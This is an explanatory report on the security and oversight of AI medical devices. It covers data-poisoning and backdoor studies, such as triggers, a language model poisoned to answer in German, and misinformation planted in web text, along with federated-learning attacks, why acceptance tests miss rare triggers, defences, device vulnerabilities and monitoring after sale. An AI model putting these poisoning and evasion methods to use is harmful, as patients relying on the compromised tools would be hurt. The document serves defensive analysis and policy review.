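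The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, and the rate rose to 60.5 percent. The network still almost never misread unpatched digits as 7. When they instead added the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the rate fell to 6.2 percent, so the amount of data alone can't explain the increase.

Their explanation is that the clean images provide a contrast. In the poisoned images, the patch always appears with one of the digits 0 to 4, so the network can't tell which of the two goes with the label 7. Clean images of the same digits point to the patch. Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model:

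L = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q × n<sub>c</sub>))

L measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the attacker's intended behaviour the model shows when the trigger is present. There are n<sub>p</sub> poisoned examples and n<sub>c</sub> clean ones, and q measures, also from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger.

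With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76. The researchers ran an experiment of this size, using poisoned examples meant to make a language model answer in German whenever the user's name was Michael. The share of German answers rose from 0 to 72 percent.

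As a precaution, a maker might train a trial model on a new hospital's scans alone, find nothing wrong, and then combine them with scans from other hospitals. If the poisoned scans carry a distinctive mark, the backdoor might appear only in the model trained on the combined data, so the maker needs to test that model too.

Clarke and colleagues tested only the digit reader and two small language models, using poisoned examples they made themselves. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data they added. They suggest removing features that identify the source of the data before merging, but have not tested this.

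### Training shared among hospitals

Hospitals that don't want to share patient records can use federated learning to train a model together. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changed parameters to a central server, which combines them. The server never receives the records, so it can't check them for tampering.

In *Secure yet fragile* (2026), Fime, Samiha and colleagues simulated this arrangement with five participants and tested four ways of combining their work. The table shows the results when compromised participants planted a backdoor in a model that classifies bowel tissue. The ranges cover three strengths of attack.

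| Method | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy on clean images afterwards | Attack success on images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg: average all parameters | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.9% |
| FedProx: also limit how far each participant's model can move | 75.5% | 76.0–76.3% | 51–56% |
| FedBN: keep some layers local | 72.9% | 37–41% | 49–66% |
| FedPer: keep the final classifier local | 75.8% | 82–83% | 9–11% |

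The attack on FedAvg succeeded almost every time, but it also ruined the model's accuracy, so any ordinary test would have caught it. The attack on FedProx would be more dangerous in practice. It worked on only about half of the images with the trigger, but accuracy on clean images did not fall, so a maker checking only accuracy would have released the model. The attack did poorly against FedPer on these images, but on images of kidney cells it succeeded every time and accuracy fell to 32 percent.

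A server can also try to identify and exclude suspicious participants. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested seven defences against attackers who knew how each one worked. Most failed when one or two of the 20 participants were malicious. *MARS* (2025) presents a newer defence that identified every attacker, with no false alarms, across a range of attacker proportions. This result is encouraging, but the failures in *Hammer and Anvil* are a reason not to rely on the new defence until outsiders have tested it with attacks designed to defeat it.

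### Why an acceptance test can miss the poison

Suppose an attacker chooses a trigger that appears by chance in 1 in 100,000 ordinary cases, and the maker tests the update on 2,000 randomly chosen cases. The probability that the test includes at least one case with the trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)<sup>2,000</sup> ≈ 2%

The update will almost certainly pass. Even if one such case appears, it adds one error in 2,000, which looks like an ordinary mistake. The maker would need about 300,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

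A trigger this rare will seldom harm anyone by accident. The attacker has to insert it into the scans of chosen patients, and access controls can make that harder. An attacker could instead use a trigger that some patients already carry, such as a particular implant that shows up on a scan. The attacker then needs no further access, but the trigger has to be common enough to do damage, which makes the maker more likely to notice it.

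That chance can still be small. Suppose 1 in 200 patients has the implant, and the test includes scans from 200 patients with bleeds. On average, one of them will have the implant. If the backdoor makes the tool miss that patient's bleed, sensitivity falls by half a percentage point, well within a two-point margin. But among 20,000 patients with bleeds, about 100 would have the implant, and the tool would miss all their bleeds. Testing patients with implants separately would expose the problem, but the maker would have to think to do it.

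A poisoned model can also pass a test when the attack uses no trigger. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre whose researchers led the work, corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the training data with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful output. Widely used medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models.

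This is probably because such benchmarks consist mostly of exam questions with fixed answers. A model can answer them correctly and still repeat a false claim when a patient asks about something the exam doesn't cover.

The researchers also showed how an attacker might get the misinformation into a training set by hiding a fake article in a web page's code, where people won't see it, shortly before a scheduled collection of web text. Their example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. A device maker that trains only on hospital records isn't exposed to this attack, but one that builds on a general language model is exposed to whatever text the model's supplier collected.

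### What each defence can do

According to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, the Australian guidance, which other governments' cybersecurity agencies also issued, recommends checking data on arrival, considering cryptographic signatures and hashes, and requiring certification from data providers. These measures protect a file after it leaves its source, but do little to stop an employee from submitting a false label through the proper system.

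Good records of where data came from are most useful after someone discovers an attack. If the maker knows which hospital supplied each scan and which scans went into each version of the model, it can identify the affected versions and retrain without the bad data. Without those records, it may have to discard everything.

A sealed test set, which nobody involved in training can see or change, prevents an attacker from corrupting the training and test labels together. The test set should also come from different sources than the training data, or the same dishonest annotator could label both. Sealing the test set does not make it more likely to contain a rare trigger.

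*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false medical facts into a language model by changing 1.1 percent of its parameters, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. Signature checks on updates would detect such a change if someone made it after the maker signed the model, but they would not detect a model that the maker trained on poisoned data and then signed.

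Releasing an update to a few hospitals first works well for catching common faults, but it can miss rare triggers. If those hospitals process 10,000 scans during the trial, a trigger found in 1 in 100,000 cases has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing, and someone would still have to notice the error. An attacker who controls the trigger can wait until the trial is over to use it.

The maker can learn more from a trial by running the old and new versions side by side and having specialists review the cases on which they disagree. Abtahi and colleagues propose a broader comparison, across several past versions and models from different suppliers, to find disagreements concentrated in one group of patients. They acknowledge that nobody has validated this method or worked out how many alerts it would produce. It would fail if all the models had learned from the same poisoned data.

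Returning to an earlier version is quick once someone has found the problem, but Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months. This estimate is their judgment rather than a measurement. A device updated quarterly would go through two to four versions in that time. If each version trains on all the data collected so far, every version since the attack may contain the backdoor. The maker then has to return to the last version before the attack, lose the improvements made since, and remove the poisoned data before retraining.

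Another option for language models is to check their output. Alber and colleagues built a fact-checker that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 percent of harmful content from poisoned models, but that figure doesn't show how often it would flag correct advice.

A maker can also design a model so that people can check its intermediate steps. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of Dynasmile, an orthodontic system that converts video of a smile into 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements. If poisoning moved a landmark to an anatomically impossible position, a simple rule would catch it. A shift of a millimetre could still look normal, so these checks work best against large errors.

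### Whether regulators require these defences

In its guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), FDA asks for several of these defences, including separate test data and a way to restore earlier versions, but mainly to guard against ordinary errors. Only its question about malicious changes to the data directly addresses poisoning.

FDA notes that these are only recommendations, but a maker has to follow its plan once the agency has authorised it. A reviewer who wants sealed test data or a search for backdoors therefore has the most influence before authorisation. The binding security duties in section 524B cover the update server, but it is less clear whether they cover a database used only for training.

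Abtahi and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act and Medical Device Regulation lack specific requirements for adversarial testing. Article 15 of the AI Act does not prescribe a particular test, as they say, but from August 2028 it is due to require measures against data poisoning where appropriate. The maker will have to defend its choice to its notified body.

### The danger of not updating

Never retraining a model prevents poisoning through updates, but it also leaves the model's known flaws in place. A frozen model's accuracy can also drift even without an attacker, according to *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a summary of the same guidance by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

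Suppose hospitals using the brain-scan tool see 20,000 patients with bleeds a year, and new scanners have lowered the tool's sensitivity from 90 to 85 percent. If the maker doesn't retrain the tool, it will miss 1,000 more bleeds a year than it did before. The implant backdoor in the earlier example would affect about 100 patients a year. Not retraining would therefore do more harm than the attack, even if the attack were certain to happen.

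The comparison could go the other way if the old model still worked well or the attacker chose a more common trigger. The maker also can't reliably estimate how likely an attack is. But it can reduce the risk without giving up updates by retraining when there is a measured problem to fix, using scans from a few hospitals whose data it can trace, and having specialists confirm the labels.

Continuous learning is much harder to defend. If a device adjusts itself after every correction from a user, a dishonest user can corrupt it directly by entering false corrections, and there may be no time to check the data or test the new model before it is used on the next patient.

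## Do exploitability ratings hold up against real attackers?

FDA asks device makers to rate how easily an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, because it thinks nobody can calculate how likely an attack is. This works only if experts can judge exploitability reasonably well and a rating made before sale is still roughly right years later. The best-known cases involve conventional devices, but AI-enabled devices can have the same weaknesses in their radios, network connections and updates.

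### Device flaws since 2008

In each of these five cases, someone showed that an attacker could interfere with a device that patients depended on.

| Device | Public warning | Where the attacker has to be | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic Maximo defibrillator | Academic study, 2008 | Within a few centimetres, as tested | Prototype defences for future implants |
| Hospira Symbiq infusion pump | FDA, 31 July 2015 | On the hospital network | Switch to another pump |
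| Abbott pacemakers, 465,000 of them in US patients | FDA, 29 August 2017 | Within radio range | Software update at a clinic |
| Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps, about 4,000 US patients | FDA, 27 June 2019 | Nearby | Replacement pump |
| Contec CMS8000 patient monitor | FDA, 30 January 2025 | Anywhere with a network route to the monitor | Patch five months later that removes networking |

At the time of these warnings, neither FDA nor the researchers knew of any patient whom an attacker had harmed through the flaws.

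In the defibrillator study, *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues recorded the radio signals between the implant and the machine that doctors use to adjust it, worked out the format, and sent their own commands from a computer-controlled radio. They could read the patient's name and diagnosis, switch off treatment and order an electric shock. They could also keep the implant's radio active, which might drain its battery. An attacker who got hold of a doctor's machine wouldn't need to work out the signal format, and the machines the researchers tested had no technical means of keeping out unauthorised users.

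The team tested one model, outside a patient's body, and didn't try to extend the range. But newer implants could already use a second radio band meant for longer distances. If a maker had rated the risk as low because an attacker must almost touch the patient, it could not have reused that rating for its next model.

Hospira and an independent researcher confirmed that someone on a hospital's network could take control of the Symbiq infusion pump and change the dose, according to the American Hospital Association (2015). FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (2015) covered versions 3.13 and earlier. Hospira had announced in May 2013 that it would retire the pump, according to MD+DI's *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses* (2015), but hospitals were still using it more than two years later.

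A stranger nearby could connect wirelessly to some Medtronic insulin pumps and make them deliver too much insulin or none. Medtronic could not update the pumps' software, so it recalled them and offered patients other models. FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) told patients who were waiting for a replacement to keep the pump's serial number private and watch their blood sugar closely. RAPS reported that FDA's Suzanne Schwartz called the risk of harm "significant" if nobody dealt with the flaw, but she did not say how likely an attack was.

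The Contec monitor had a backdoor, here meaning a hidden function in ordinary software that lets someone bypass its security controls. Once connected to the internet, it also sent patients' data outside the hospital or home. CISA (2025) rated the flaws 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS version 4, with low attack complexity, and warned that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once. FDA gives makers a very similar scenario as an example of harm to many patients.

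Contec's patch came 153 days after the warning, compared with the 60 days FDA allows for uncontrolled risks. It also removed the ability to watch a patient from another room. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), the agency had authorised the monitors only with a wired connection, but some may have been on sale with wireless. An analyst scoring the design FDA reviewed would have missed both the wireless connection and the backdoor, because a threat model covers only the features its author knows about.

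As with altered scans, the lack of known injuries is only weak evidence that nobody attacked these devices. The five cases include no known attacks, so they can't be used to tell whether attackers prefer flaws with high scores. They do show that testers can find serious weaknesses before any known injuries.

### When experts disagree about a flaw

The pacemaker case began in August 2016, when Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, published a report alleging security flaws in cardiac devices made by St. Jude Medical. St. Jude contested the claims and sued for defamation, according to The Washington Times (2017). Abbott then bought St. Jude and released a first software update in January 2017. The update for the pacemakers followed in August, a year after the report.

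Both sides had money at stake, so their disagreement may be a poor guide to how independent experts would judge the same evidence. The official scores are more informative. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) gave 7.5 to a flaw that let a nearby attacker send commands, 5.3 to one that let an attacker run down the battery, and 3.1 to the unencrypted transmission of patient data.

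All three had the same exploitability. The attacker had to be within radio range (0.62) and the attack was complex (0.44), but it required no special access (0.85) and no action by anyone else (0.85):

8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 1.6

The scores differ only because the technical impacts differ, and CVSS measures those much as it would for an office computer. It counts a drained pacemaker battery as a loss of availability, like a server going offline, although the patient may need an operation to replace the device.

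The complexity rating is the easiest to dispute. If a second analyst had rated it low (0.77) instead of high, exploitability would have been 2.8 and the command flaw's score 8.8. If the maker accepts risks of this severity when exploitability is below 2, it could leave the flaw alone under the first analyst's rating but would have to fix it under the second's.

This calculation shows how much depends on one judgment, but not how often analysts disagree. To find out, FDA could give the same device flaws to several analysts, with and without MITRE's rubric, and publish the spread of their scores. Until someone does that, a reviewer has good reason to ask how the decision would change if one rating were a step higher or lower.

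### Attacks that went around the device

Attackers did a great deal of damage in 2026 without breaking into a device. MedTech Dive reports that device makers had faced few attacks over the previous several years, but by early September at least ten medical technology companies had disclosed one in 2026, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). The research firm Comparitech estimates that attacks on health care businesses such as drug companies, billing firms and technology suppliers rose 35 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, according to Digital Health Insights.

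The cyberattack on Stryker, which makes surgical equipment and implants, delayed patients' treatment. On 11 March 2026 it disrupted the company's Microsoft systems worldwide, stopping orders, manufacturing and shipping. A pro-Iranian group called Handala claimed responsibility, but neither Stryker nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed this when Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) was published. Some hospitals had to reschedule operations planned for the following week because implants made for particular patients hadn't arrived, according to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026).

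Stryker was fully operational again by 10 April, about a month after the attack, but was still catching up on orders at the end of July, according to headlines in MedTech Dive's *Cybersecurity* (2026). In late August, an attack on Boston Scientific disrupted its operations worldwide and affected its ability to process and ship orders (Zipp, 2026, *Boston Scientific's ordering, shipping disrupted in cyberattack*). Boston Scientific recovered faster than Stryker, in a little over two weeks.

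Some of the intruders got in by deceiving people. Posttoday describes a phishing attack on an employee of Intuitive Surgical, which makes surgical robots, and a deception that let attackers take over a contractor's account at the equipment supplier AdaptHealth. Several of the companies said their devices were unaffected because the devices ran on separate networks. Early statements by a company under attack can be wrong. Stryker first reported that it had found no malware, then discovered a malicious file that the attackers had used to hide their activity. It still maintained that its products were safe, and its explanation fits FDA's advice to assume that any network around a device may be hostile.

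These attacks show a limit to what a device's rating can cover. FDA asks makers to consider the whole "medical device system", which includes hospital networks and update servers, and it counts a delay in care as harm if the device or system is unavailable. But a maker's ordering software is not obviously part of that system. Even excellent scores for every Stryker implant and robot would not have prevented the delays to surgery.

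Attacks on hospitals can delay care in a similar way. FDA cites a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to send patients elsewhere. Even a sound threat model for a scanner in that hospital might not help a patient whose ambulance was diverted.

### What AI does to the rating

CVSS has no rating for how skilled an attacker must be. For the Abbott pacemakers, CISA noted separately that an attacker would need "high skill" and that no attack code was publicly available. CVSS version 3 has an optional adjustment for whether working code exists, but this lowers a score by at most 9 percent. If an AI model wrote working code for the pacemaker attack, the main score would stay at 7.5, even though far more people could carry out the attack.

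FDA's own definition of exploitability is broader, so a maker can take skill into account. The danger is that the maker rates a device as hard to exploit because attacks require skill, even as that requirement is disappearing. Halperin's team included specialists in computer science and electrical engineering who had to decode the defibrillator's signals themselves. If software can do most of that work, an attacker needs less training but still has to get close to the patient. An attacker doesn't have to be near the patient to reach a brain-scan tool on a hospital network, so AI is likely to make that tool's rating out of date sooner than the rating of an implant with a short radio range.

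AI has already made attacks cheaper. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre found their methods faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The US government counts health care as critical infrastructure, but neither warning measures attacks on medical devices.

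AI also helps people find flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that attackers were still exploiting about 1.4 percent of the flaws.

The steady percentage supports the use of ratings, because a maker that treated every flaw as an emergency would waste nearly all its effort. But if the total number of flaws doubles and the percentage stays the same, attackers exploit twice as many. Suppose researchers used to find 20 flaws a year in a device's software components and now find 40. If each flaw independently has a 1.4 percent chance of being exploited, the chance that attackers exploit at least one rises from about 25 to 43 percent. The maker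 also has twice as many flaws to assess, and a hurried analyst is more likely to give one the wrong score.

Defenders can use the same tools. In August 2026 the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, set up a team to write guides on defending against the most capable AI models and on using them for defence, MedTech Dive reported. A maker that tests its device with AI before sale can fix what it finds at little cost. Once the device is in patients or on hospital wards, fixing a flaw may be harder than finding it.

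### Why flaws last so long in devices

Englert writes in TechNation that the Contec monitor came on the market around 2005, so it was about 20 years old when FDA issued its warning. Even for a device with a ten-year life, an exploitability rating made in 2026 would have to remain sound until 2036.

A device maker can't release a security patch as freely as a browser maker can, because it has to show that the patch doesn't interfere with the device's medical function, and some software changes need a new application to FDA, as Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* notes. The pacemaker update took about three minutes, but patients had to visit a clinic to get it, according to the American Hospital Association (2017). FDA advised doctors to discuss it at the next scheduled appointment. Patients seen every six months would wait three months on average, on top of the year since the first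 public allegations.

Abbott warned that the update itself could erase a pacemaker's settings or, at worst, stop the device working, so doctors were to consider having a temporary pacemaker ready for patients who depended on theirs. If one update in 50,000 caused a complete failure (an invented figure), updating all 465,000 pacemakers would cause about nine failures, while there were no known attacks.

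CISA told doctors to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of the update. An exploitability score of 1.6 doesn't help much, because the doctor needs to know whether an attack is more or less likely than a malfunction from the update, which has a one in 50,000 chance. FDA avoids estimating the likelihood of an attack in the security assessment, but a patient's choice between a possible attack and a possible malfunction depends on it. The doctor can only make a rough guess, and might reasonably advise a politician to have the update and a frail patient to wait.

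Hospitals face similar delays with equipment on their wards. FDA told clinicians not to install the Contec patch themselves because installation required specialised expertise. Hospital technicians had to contact the company for the software and instructions, then find a time when each monitor wasn't in use. If they couldn't install the patch, FDA advised them to keep the monitor off the network.

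Ageing cryptography can make many devices vulnerable at once. A device usually verifies a digital signature to check that an update comes from its maker. If attackers learn to forge that kind of signature, they can send malicious software to every device that relies on it. Forgery may have been practically impossible when the maker rated the risk, but it can become feasible even if nobody finds a flaw in the device. In October 2026 MedTech Dive reported that health care organisations were underprepared for quantum computers, which could break the encryption that protects patient data. A maker can switch to newer cryptographic methods if the device has enough memory and processing power. Otherwise it may have to replace the hardware, as Medtronic did with its insulin pumps.

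Section 524B may make some old devices harder to improve. When a change requires a new application, the section applies even to old hardware that can't be patched. Morgan Lewis found that FDA's 2025 guidance doesn't explain how such a device could comply. A maker that wants to make a modest improvement may therefore have to redesign the whole device or leave it as it is.

### Enforcement

FDA responded to the Hospira, Abbott, Medtronic and Contec flaws mainly with public warnings and advice. A maker can also face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover money from companies that deceive it. Whistleblowers can start these lawsuits.

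In 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle such a case. A whistleblower alleged that the company had ignored vulnerabilities in its products and so misrepresented them in federal grants and contracts, including some with the National Institutes of Health. The law firm Morgan Lewis says the complaint and settlement relied on FDA's older quality rules and did not mention section 524B. It expects the newer law to give prosecutors a clearer basis for such cases, because makers now have to make specific statements to FDA about their devices' security.

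This kind of enforcement doesn't depend on an attack, which is useful because attacks are hard to detect. It also gives makers a reason to be honest about exploitability, since an employee who knows that a rating is false can report it. But the Act punishes knowing or reckless falsehoods, so it wouldn't apply to a maker that sincerely underestimated its attackers. And a settlement over federal contracts doesn't by itself fix or replace the vulnerable machines.

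Patients can sue over stolen data. In 2026, the dialysis company DaVita agreed to pay $15 million to settle a proposed class action over a 2025 breach that affected 2.7 million people, according to MedTech Dive. Such lawsuits encourage companies to protect their records, but they don't necessarily encourage them to protect the settings on a dialysis machine.

### The case for keeping exploitability

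FDA can reply that it never meant a rating made at launch to be permanent, which is why it tells makers to either assume the worst case or justify a milder rating for the device's whole life.

Assuming the worst about attackers' skill works well when AI makes that skill easier to acquire. If the analyst had rated the pacemaker attack as low in complexity from the start, its exploitability would have been 2.8, and improvements in AI could not have made the complexity rating any worse. The maker could still set priorities, because a pacemaker that an attacker must approach in person would rank below a brain-scan tool open to the whole hospital network, which scored 3.9 in the earlier example. The obstacles still counted in the score mostly concern access, such as distance and passwords, and a tester can check those directly.

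The other option, justifying a milder rating, is now much harder. The maker would have to predict what attackers will be able to do in ten years, which is hardly easier than predicting how often they will attack. A reviewer could reasonably reject an attacker's lack of skill as a reason for a milder rating, and ask what would stop someone who already had working attack code.

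## Does monitoring after sale detect failing AI devices?

Accuracy test results can go out of date, just as a security rating can, so FDA and the EU both expect makers to keep collecting evidence once a device is in use. There are more devices to monitor every year, and FDA's list of AI-enabled devices grew from 1,451 entries to 1,614 in the year to September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

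### What makers must report

In the United States, a maker must tell FDA when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five working days if preventing a serious risk to public health requires quick action. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too, and doctors can report voluntarily. FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

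Under the EU's MDR, a maker has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died or become seriously and unexpectedly ill, and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. It must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents. When it corrects a device already in use, it sends customers a field safety notice, which national regulators publish on their websites.

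The EU MDR's definition of an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance. Drift fits that definition more easily than the American definition of a malfunction, but the maker still has to detect the deterioration.

### Why a wrong answer may leave no report

If the hypothetical brain-scan tool fails to flag a bleed, the radiologist will probably find it later and carry on working. If the radiologist misses it too and the patient comes back worse, the hospital will probably treat the case as the radiologist's mistake. The software won't have crashed or shown an error message, and a tool with 90 percent sensitivity is expected to miss one bleed in ten.

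*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why a single case often can't show whether a model has failed. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The model may still be accurate, because one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients an 80 percent chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. The reporting system collects individual cases, which can't reveal this fault unless they are looked at as a group.

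A useless device can also go unreported. Doctors who find that a triage tool doesn't help them may stop looking at it, and nobody is required to tell FDA.

### What the American reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI-enabled devices, all cleared through a 510(k), to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, account for 594 of the reports (63 percent). Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced more than 98 percent of the reports, but the four largest product codes in their own breakdown add up to only 82 percent. Either way, most AI-enabled devices have few or no reports in the database.

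The two products at the top may not be worse than the others. Their makers may be more careful about reporting, and MAUDE doesn't record how often hospitals and patients use a device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

Many reports also lack details an investigator would need. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 73 percent omitted whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43 percent of reports on medical devices in general. Two reports recorded a death, but neither family thought the device was responsible. Another recorded an injury after a heart analysis wrongly came back negative, and the maker traced the mistake to a human analyst.

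Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a more worrying case, TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had seven reported malfunctions and one reported injury in about three years on the market without AI. After its maker added AI in 2021, FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

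The increase is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show that the AI caused the injuries. Surgeons may have used the system more often after 2021, and the reports rarely explain what went wrong. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury.

Outsiders can rarely resolve such disagreements. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

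Across FDA's whole list, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may still include model errors, because a nurse who sees a wrong reading cannot tell whether the sensor or the model produced it.

### What recalls add

A recall is better evidence of a fault than a report, because the maker has accepted that something needs correcting. In American usage, "recall" covers repairs and software fixes as well as removals.

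For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched FDA's recall database for 950 AI-enabled devices in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3 percent of the total), and 109 of the recalls involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for company type, clearance year and medical specialty.

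About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Reuters presents this as double the recall rate, but the figure measures how soon after clearance the recalls happened. Part of the difference may come from the age of the devices, since a product cleared in 2023 had not been on the market long enough to be recalled in its third year. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

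A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between clinical evidence and recalls. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time makers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent for those with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with no information about a clinical study had a hazard of recall only 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95 percent credible interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect.

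The type of product mattered more. Makers recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1 percent of stand-alone programs. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for product type, which may be one reason they found a stronger link.

Ren and colleagues also looked for warnings in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled. In those 22 cases the maker may have found the fault itself before anyone was hurt, which is how a quality system should work. But a regulator or hospital relying on public reports would have had no warning about half of the recalled devices.

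According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2 percent of AI-enabled devices cleared by July 2023 had adverse event reports and 5.8 percent had recalls, both lower than for other 510(k) devices. These low rates are hard to interpret because software that measures a scan may well be safer than a catheter, but its failures are also easier to overlook.

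### A weak model in wide use

Hundreds of American hospitals were using a sepsis model from Epic, an electronic health records company, before outside researchers published a large test of it. The model warned staff about patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed 67 percent of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

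These figures describe an old version of the model. Epic revised it in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. FDA had not authorised the original, but in 2024 it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a sepsis tool from another company. The lesson about monitoring still applies, because it took a university hospital with its own data scientists to show how poorly the model worked there.

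### How many patients it takes to notice drift

Suppose a tool had a sensitivity of 90 percent when FDA reviewed it, and a hospital wants to know if it has fallen to 85. The hospital accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall. The standard formula for a one-sided test gives the number of patients with the disease that it needs:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250

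If 1 percent of the people screened have the disease, the hospital has to screen about 25,000 people to find 250 patients. Smaller drops in the device's performance take far longer to detect.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Patients with the disease needed | People screened at 1% prevalence | Extra missed cases in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 7,000 | 7 |
| 85% | 250 | 25,000 | 13 |
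| 88% | 1,470 | 147,000 | 29 |

The last column shows that a small decline can lead to more missed cases than a large one before anyone notices it. A fall to 80 percent leads to about seven missed cases by the time the test is likely to detect it, while a fall to 88 percent leads to 29.

Hospitals can detect a fall in sensitivity much sooner by pooling their data. A hospital that sees 100 patients with brain bleeds a year would need two and a half years to collect the 250 cases needed to detect a fall to 85 percent. If all the hospitals using the tool see 20,000 such patients a year, as in the earlier example, they could collect 250 cases in under five days. But a serious problem at one site may barely change the pooled figure. If sensitivity falls to 50 percent at one of 100 equally busy hospitals, overall sensitivity drops by only 0.4 percentage points. That hospital could detect the fall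 from about eight patients of its own, so it should check its own results as well as the pooled ones.

These calculations assume that someone knows which patients had the disease. Doctors may not find a missed cancer until the next screening, a year or more later, and some patients never get the right diagnosis. If a tool catches 85 of 100 cancers and doctors later discover only five of the 15 it missed, the records will show that it caught 85 of 90, a sensitivity of 94 percent rather than the true 85 percent.

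Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that runs this test on a new group of patients every month has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year, even if nothing has changed. It can reduce that chance by setting a stricter threshold, but then it needs more patients to detect a real fall in performance.

### Monitoring without waiting for diagnoses

Hospitals can get faster warnings by monitoring the model's inputs, such as patients' ages or the brightness of scans. This might reveal a change caused by a new scanner on its first day of use. However, many changes in the inputs don't affect accuracy, and staff who investigate several harmless ones may start ignoring the warnings. This method also can't detect concept drift, because the inputs look the same as before.

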